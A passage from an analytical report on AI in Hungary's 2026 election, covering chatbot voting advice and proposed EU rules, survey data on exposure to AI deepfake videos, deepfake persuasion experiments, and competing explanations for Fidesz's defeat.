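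The study also provides little evidence about later versions of the chatbots or about people with a paid subscription. Liberties tested only on laptops and in new sessions, while many users ask on a phone, and a chatbot may adapt its answers to their earlier conversations. Repeating the same ten requests shows how consistent a chatbot is with one voter, but not how it would respond to someone who agrees with Tisza on health care and Fidesz on migration.

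Using a chatbot to learn about politics may be less risky than asking it to choose a party. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Someone could learn a lot about pensions from a chatbot and still get a wrong answer when they ask it which party shares their views.

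### Replies and duties

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have replied publicly to the Liberties study. An OpenAI spokesperson did respond to the American study, saying that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default and should not lean in any political direction. The spokesperson also objected that the researchers had used the interface for software developers and required ChatGPT to name a candidate, whereas the consumer app refused to choose. That objection does not apply to the Hungarian test, because Liberties used the same free apps as ordinary voters and let the chatbots decline.

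Liberties wants the Commission to treat ChatGPT and Gemini as very large search engines under the DSA, which would require their providers to assess and reduce risks to elections. It concedes that the law is open to interpretation on this point. Chatbots help people find information, as search engines do, but they also write a personal answer. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that Liberties justifies the change as "equal regulatory treatment". Simon also points to the AI Act, under which providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce foreseeable harm to democratic processes.

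Liberties argues that companies should not offer personal voting advice unless it is accurate, consistent and transparent. Until then, chatbots should send people to official election sites or established voting-advice tools. With a clear link to the list of parties on the ballot, a voter leaning towards Tisza could at least have seen that Momentum was not running.

Getting companies to comply could be difficult. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks. Weeks later, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates in Brazil's 2026 election, and all three still ranked them.

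## What voters noticed and whether the AI campaign changed votes

The best evidence of what Hungarians made of the AI videos comes from a survey that Political Capital commissioned shortly before the election. The polling company Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026 and weighted the answers to match the census by gender, age, education and type of settlement. The table shows the main results that Demény and colleagues report, each converted into a share of all adults.

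| Answer | Result | Out of | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI | 73% | All respondents | 73% |
| Saw such videos at least "fairly often" | 71% | Those who had seen them | 52% |
| Had been unsure whether a video was real | 52% | Those who had seen them | 38% |
| Had believed a video and later learned it was AI | 37% | Probably those who had seen them | 27% |
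| Found such videos in politics entirely unacceptable | 90% | All respondents | 90% |

### How many people had been fooled

Political Capital's publications give different bases for the 37 per cent figure. The April study gives it as a share "of respondents", as does its Hungarian edition, while the July study reports that the videos misled more than a third of those who encountered them. The July version is more plausible, because the figure comes directly from a question that only people who had seen such videos could answer. It implies that 0.37 × 0.73 ≈ 27 per cent of adults had been fooled at least once, or about 2.2 million people if the 8.1 million registered voters were fooled at the same rate. If the April wording is right, the number is about 3 million.

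Neither number measures how many people the campaign deceived. Respondents said that they had once believed "a video", which could have been unrelated to the election, such as a fake investment advertisement. But they could report a mistake only if they had discovered it, so anyone who still believed that Magyar had given the speech about pension cuts would not have been counted as deceived.

The survey also found that 63 per cent of respondents thought they could spot AI videos, but only 14 per cent thought the average user could. Demény and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own ability, but the gap could also mean that people underestimate everyone else. Medián did not show respondents any videos, so the survey measured confidence rather than skill. People under 30 were the most confident, rating themselves 4.3 out of 5 on average, while those aged 65 and over rated themselves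 below 3.

### Why fewer Fidesz supporters reported seeing the videos

Eighty-eight per cent of Tisza supporters said they had seen political AI videos, compared with 53 per cent of Fidesz supporters. The gap is surprising at first, because people who follow Fidesz politicians on Facebook should have seen those politicians' videos more often than anyone else.

The wording of the question offers an explanation. Medián asked about videos that respondents *believed* were made or altered with AI. Someone who had watched the pension deepfake and taken it for a real speech would truthfully have answered no. A positive answer therefore required both seeing a video and recognising it. Suppose that 90 per cent of both groups had seen at least one. The survey would still have produced roughly the same results if nearly all the Tisza supporters but only six in ten Fidesz supporters had recognised what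 they saw:

- Tisza: 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 88 per cent
- Fidesz: 0.90 × 0.59 ≈ 53 per cent

These recognition rates are invented, but other answers fit the same pattern. Fidesz supporters rated their ability to spot AI at 3.2 out of 5, while Tisza supporters rated theirs above 4. Younger and more educated people were also more likely to report seeing AI videos.

Actual exposure may have differed too. Older people may spend less time on social media, and Tisza supporters may have seen the videos mainly because opposition politicians and independent media were criticising them. Some Fidesz supporters may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that their own side was using manipulated videos. Medián could have separated exposure from recognition by describing three or four well-known videos and asking respondents whether they had seen each one and whether it showed something real.

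Until someone does that, the 53 per cent may mean either that many Fidesz supporters avoided the videos, which would be good news for them, or that many watched them without realising what they were.

### Disapproval is not immunity

Many Fidesz supporters also rejected AI in politics. About 30 per cent of the electorate voted for Fidesz. If its supporters made up a similar share of the sample, at least two thirds of them called the practice entirely unacceptable, even if all the respondents who did not were Fidesz supporters. An earlier Publicus Institute telephone survey of 1,002 people, conducted in November 2025, had a similar result. According to Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025), 81 per cent of respondents regarded deceptive AI videos as election fraud, as did 69 per cent of Fidesz voters.

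Krekó and colleagues call this rejection a key reason why the AI campaign was "only partially successful". Political Capital's *Miért vallhat kudarcot az államilag támogatott dezinformáció* (2026), the Hungarian edition of the July study, also cites disapproval among Fidesz voters as part of the explanation. But people can dislike a technique without blaming the party that uses it. In the Publicus survey, 78 per cent of opposition supporters thought Fidesz was using AI videos deceptively. Only 26 per cent of undecided voters, whom Fidesz most needed to win over, said the same, while 4 per cent accused Tisza and about 70 per cent did not single out either party.

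People can also be influenced by a video they disapprove of. Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that political manipulation is acceptable, just as few people say they like attack advertisements. The 90 per cent figure shows that Fidesz was breaking a widely shared norm, but not that doing so lost the party votes.

### Experiments with fakes that people knew were fake

Demény and colleagues argue that deepfakes can influence people who know the videos are fake. Their most direct evidence comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, in which University of Bristol psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments with 673 participants in total.

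In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting he had taken a bribe. The researchers had replaced the actor's face with another man's. A control group watched a version in which a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

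Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. After watching, everyone rated how likely the person was to be guilty and explained their answer. The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and cited something in the video as a reason.

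| Experiment | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Official (2022) | 12.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 2. Official (2023) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 3. Influencer (2024) | Not tested | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |

The second experiment shows how much of the deepfake's influence survived the specific warning, because it includes both a control video and a deepfake without a warning:

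- without a warning: 86.5 − 10.4 = 76.1 percentage points
- with the specific warning: 47.1 − 10.4 = 36.7 percentage points

By this measure, about half of the influence remained. Participants' average guilt ratings suggest a little over a third did. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so neither estimate is precise.

Some of the warned participants did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked separately at those who agreed that the video was a deepfake. Across the three experiments, 64 of these 129 people still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty. This is the most striking result but also the least secure, because the group probably includes people who thought the video was only "maybe" a deepfake and could reasonably give it some weight.

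Another problem is that the study used invented people, so there is no truth about John Carter's guilt outside the story. Some participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky call this "nested fiction" and say they cannot rule it out, although none of the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion.

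### How far the experiments apply to Hungary

The experiments come closest to the realistic pension deepfake, which also faked a damaging statement. In the first experiment, the warned participants also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did, and that judgement is closer to a voter's decision than one about guilt. But they knew Carter only from the experiment. By April 2026 Hungarians had been watching Magyar for two years, and most had a firm opinion of him. A short video should change that opinion much less.

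The results are less relevant to the videos that most people saw. The red-telephone scene was not evidence that a call had taken place, and the cartoon about the fox contained no confession. The film of the soldier's execution relied on fear of a future event, which Clark and Lewandowsky did not study. Their participants also watched one video once and answered immediately. Fidesz and NEM repeated their stories for months, which could have strengthened the effect or bored people.

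Other experiments come closer to measuring votes. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared home-made political deepfakes with the same invented scandals presented in text or synthetic audio. The 443 participants formed false memories of some scandals, and in some cases the deepfakes reduced the stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20 per cent. But the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. If that also holds for Hungary, the truncated quotation about conscription in the government's pamphlet for pensioners may have done as much harm as a video.

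Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a *Communication Research* study in which people supported politicians less after watching deepfakes of them. Fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings about a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime. Giving people more reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warnings more effective.

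Together, these experiments suggest that labels reduce the influence of a realistic deepfake but do not remove it. People's ability to recognise Hungary's AI videos is therefore weak evidence that the videos were harmless.

Clark and Lewandowsky also found that a general warning that deepfakes exist did not help participants recognise the fake, but made them less certain of Carter's guilt even when the video was real. Months of crude AI videos may likewise have made Hungarians more suspicious of everything they saw, including genuine recordings.

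### Living standards and a credible challenger

Most explanations of the result start with voters' everyday lives. Political Capital's *Citizen Election Report 2026* says that the economic crises of recent years had weakened Orbán's majority until he could no longer hide the discontent. Ágnes Urbán of Mérték Media Monitor began to reconsider the power of propaganda before the vote, after hearing a podcast that predicted the result from economic data. She told Lakmusz, in an interview that Global Voices republished, that it was possible "we overestimated the role of the propaganda media a bit".

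In the same interview, Péter Krekó of Political Capital was more sceptical of economic explanations. He said that in 2022 more than half of voters had believed the opposition would send Hungarian men to the front. Demény and Krekó (2026) add in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new. In three earlier elections the government had shifted the blame to Brussels, George Soros, migrants or Zelensky.

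The two views are compatible if dissatisfied voters need a credible alternative before they switch. Magyar gave them a candidate they could imagine as prime minister. By June 2025, Medián found that 53 per cent of people considered him competent for the job, compared with 44 per cent for Orbán, and that 42 per cent expected Tisza to win, compared with 38 per cent for Fidesz. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a collection of lessons for democracy campaigners, describes this as the decisive change. It also cites the 2024 scandal over the Hungarian president's pardon of a man who had helped to cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. The scandal damaged Fidesz, which claimed to protect families.

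Magyar had overtaken Orbán on these measures about four months before NEM published its cartoon and Balázs Orbán published the pension deepfake. Disgust at those videos therefore can't have caused the shift, though it could have added to Tisza's lead later.

### Warnings, mockery and local groups

Magyar often told supporters which attacks to expect, sometimes using leaks from inside Fidesz. Psychologists call this prebunking. People who are warned about a manipulation before they meet it, ideally with a weakened example, recognise it and find it less convincing. The July study by Political Capital suggests that the warnings may also have discouraged some attacks. It mentions an alleged sex video of two prominent Tisza politicians that parts of the pro-government media may have held back because Magyar's side had already prepared the public for it.

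Laboratory research supports prebunking, but the evidence from Hungary is weaker. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports that 48 per cent of respondents in the Medián survey thought Russia was likely to interfere in the election, compared with 26 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for the EU. Urbán credits experts' warnings with giving Hungarians "surprisingly strong immunity". But nobody asked the same question before the warnings began, and many opposition voters would have suspected Russia anyway. Magyar's own warnings mainly reached his followers, who were already the least likely to believe Fidesz.

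Magyar also made fun of the videos. D-Hub's guide describes how he turned AI propaganda into his own content, and it lists Orbán's "AI offensive" as a flop. Like prebunking, mockery lets a politician answer a video without arguing about whether it is true, but it also shows the attack to more people. Urbán noticed that most Facebook commenters objected to AI images, even on pro-government media pages. Commenters are not typical voters, though, and some of the critics may have been Tisza supporters visiting those pages.

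D-Hub's guide puts more emphasis on offline campaigning. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, sometimes holding over five events in a day, and more than 2,500 local groups known as Tisza Islands campaigned for him. When asked to explain the result in two words, Máté Varga, the founder of the campaign organisation aHang, said "ground organizing". As an organiser, Varga might be expected to credit organising, but turnout did rise by more than nine points. Neighbours who canvass can also answer questions about pensions or conscription from people who never see a fact-check on Facebook.

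Urbán suggested that propaganda helped bring opponents to the polls, especially young people. That would make the AI videos counterproductive even if they convinced some Fidesz supporters. This is plausible, but turnout can rise for many reasons, and both sides may have gained from the increase.

### A leadership misled by its own media

Demény and Krekó think that Fidesz also deceived itself. For years its media had repeated that Orbán was uniquely competent and the opposition weak, and polls from friendly institutes supported this, so the leadership did not see how popular Tisza had become and kept using methods that had stopped working. Mérték Media Monitor (2026) also reports that Fidesz figures had believed their own propaganda and polls and had not expected defeat on election night.

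This may explain why Fidesz did not change course, but not why voters had left it. It is also hard to tell whether the party's confidence was sincere, since every party displays confidence until the votes are counted, and public independent polls showed a clear Tisza lead. The July study offers another reason for Fidesz's focus on war. The party had already campaigned on its achievements and on handouts, and had failed to change people's minds. Even if its leaders understood their position, they might have turned to fear because they had nothing better.

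### Fear of war declined

Figures from the research institute Policy Solutions are the strongest sign that the campaign's central message failed. In 2025, 46 per cent of Hungarians regarded war as an immediate danger. By 2026 only 29 per cent did, even though Fidesz and its allies had spent the time in between publishing films of soldiers dying and families losing their fathers.

In Medián's March survey, 62 per cent of respondents rejected the claim that Ukraine wanted to pull Hungary into the war and had EU and NATO support for this, but 78 per cent of Fidesz voters believed it. Among undecided voters, 53 per cent rejected it and 23 per cent believed it. Demény and Krekó conclude that the message still mobilised loyal voters but increasingly failed to persuade anyone else.

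However, when Medián asked who was to blame for the tension between Hungary and Ukraine, 37 per cent of undecided voters named the Ukrainian government and 28 per cent their own. Political Capital itself took this as a sign that the campaign against Ukraine had some effect outside the Fidesz camp. Voters could reject the most extreme claim, that Ukraine wanted to drag Hungary into the war, and still absorb some of the campaign's hostility towards Ukraine.

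The fall from 46 to 29 per cent also does not rule out an effect of the videos on fear. After four years without an attack on Hungary, people may have been getting used to the war next door. Without the videos, the figure might have fallen further, to 25 per cent, or only to 33 per cent if their exaggeration had made people take the danger less seriously.

### The missing comparison

None of these explanations measures what the AI videos did to the vote. Their effect is the difference between the actual result and the result in an otherwise identical campaign without them. Only the first is known. *Breaking the Spell* gives Tisza 55.3 per cent of the vote and Fidesz 36.7 per cent, a lead of 18.6 points. The list votes that Daily News Hungary published give a smaller lead, 14.6 points, but the argument is the same for both. A lead of 18.6 points is compatible with very different effects:

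- If Tisza would have led by 21 points without the videos, they improved Fidesz's position by 2.4 points.
- If it would have led by 18.6 points anyway, they made no net difference.
- If it would have led by 16 points, they cost Fidesz 2.6 points.

In the first case the videos worked, but Fidesz still lost. A zero net effect could also result from two large effects that cancel out, for example if the execution film brought 50,000 frightened Fidesz supporters and 50,000 angry Tisza supporters to the polls.

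The survey cannot show whether the AI videos changed votes. Far more Tisza supporters reported seeing them, but this is not good evidence that the videos drove voters towards Tisza. Tisza supporters may have been better at recognising AI videos, and most had chosen their party long before.

The missing comparison also leaves an apparent contradiction in the experts' accounts. According to the July study, the campaign "did not fail because of insufficient reach", the AI videos reached many people without winning over many new voters, and the loss of political advertising hurt Fidesz substantially. Urbán also finds it "hard to overestimate" the importance of the platforms' decision. But if NEM's heavily advertised AI videos won few new voters despite their enormous reach, it is less obvious why losing advertising would hurt Fidesz so much. Both claims could be true if ordinary advertisements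 persuade people and AI videos do not, but the study does not compare the two.

### How someone could have measured the effect

The most direct method would have been a randomised experiment during the campaign. Researchers would have recruited a large group of Hungarian voters and shown a random half the actual videos, such as the pension deepfake and the execution film, and the other half something unrelated. A week later, they would have asked both groups whether they intended to vote and for whom. Because chance alone would have decided who saw the videos, any difference larger than sampling error would have been an effect of watching them.

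Such an experiment has to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of *d* in a party's share *p*, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people. For a party with 40 per cent support:

- to detect a change of 5 percentage points: about 1,500 people per group
- to detect a change of 2 percentage points: about 9,400 people per group

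Medián's entire sample of 1,000 would have been too small for either, even if half had watched the videos. The experiment would also have underestimated the total effect, because many people in the comparison group would already have seen the videos on Facebook. The researchers would have had to tell participants afterwards what was false. In the experiment with homemade deepfakes, a follow-up with 300 people found no measurable lasting changes to their beliefs or memories after such a debriefing.

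A field experiment would have been more realistic. If an advertiser or Meta had randomly chosen the towns where NEM's advertisements ran, researchers could have compared polling-station results there with results in other towns. NEM had no reason to run such a test for the public's benefit, and Meta could hardly have justified deliberately showing voters advertisements it had banned.

Researchers can still look for natural experiments, and Pest County District 5 seems an obvious candidate because anonymous pages flooded it with AI war films that most of the country did not see. Researchers could compare the change in the Fidesz vote there since 2022 with the change in similar constituencies. But other deceptive pages also targeted the district, and a government minister was on the ballot. Data from a single unusual constituency cannot separate the effects of these factors. The minister lost,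 but that is little evidence of how the films affected votes, just as Orbán's defeat is little evidence of how the national campaign did.

Meta's uneven enforcement may offer a better way to test whether the campaign changed votes. Meta stopped some copies of the same NEM advertisement within an hour and let others run for days. If those copies targeted different areas, and if which copies Meta caught was largely luck, researchers could compare voting in places where the video ran for a long time with voting in places where it barely appeared. They would need Meta's internal figures on how many people saw each copy in each municipality.
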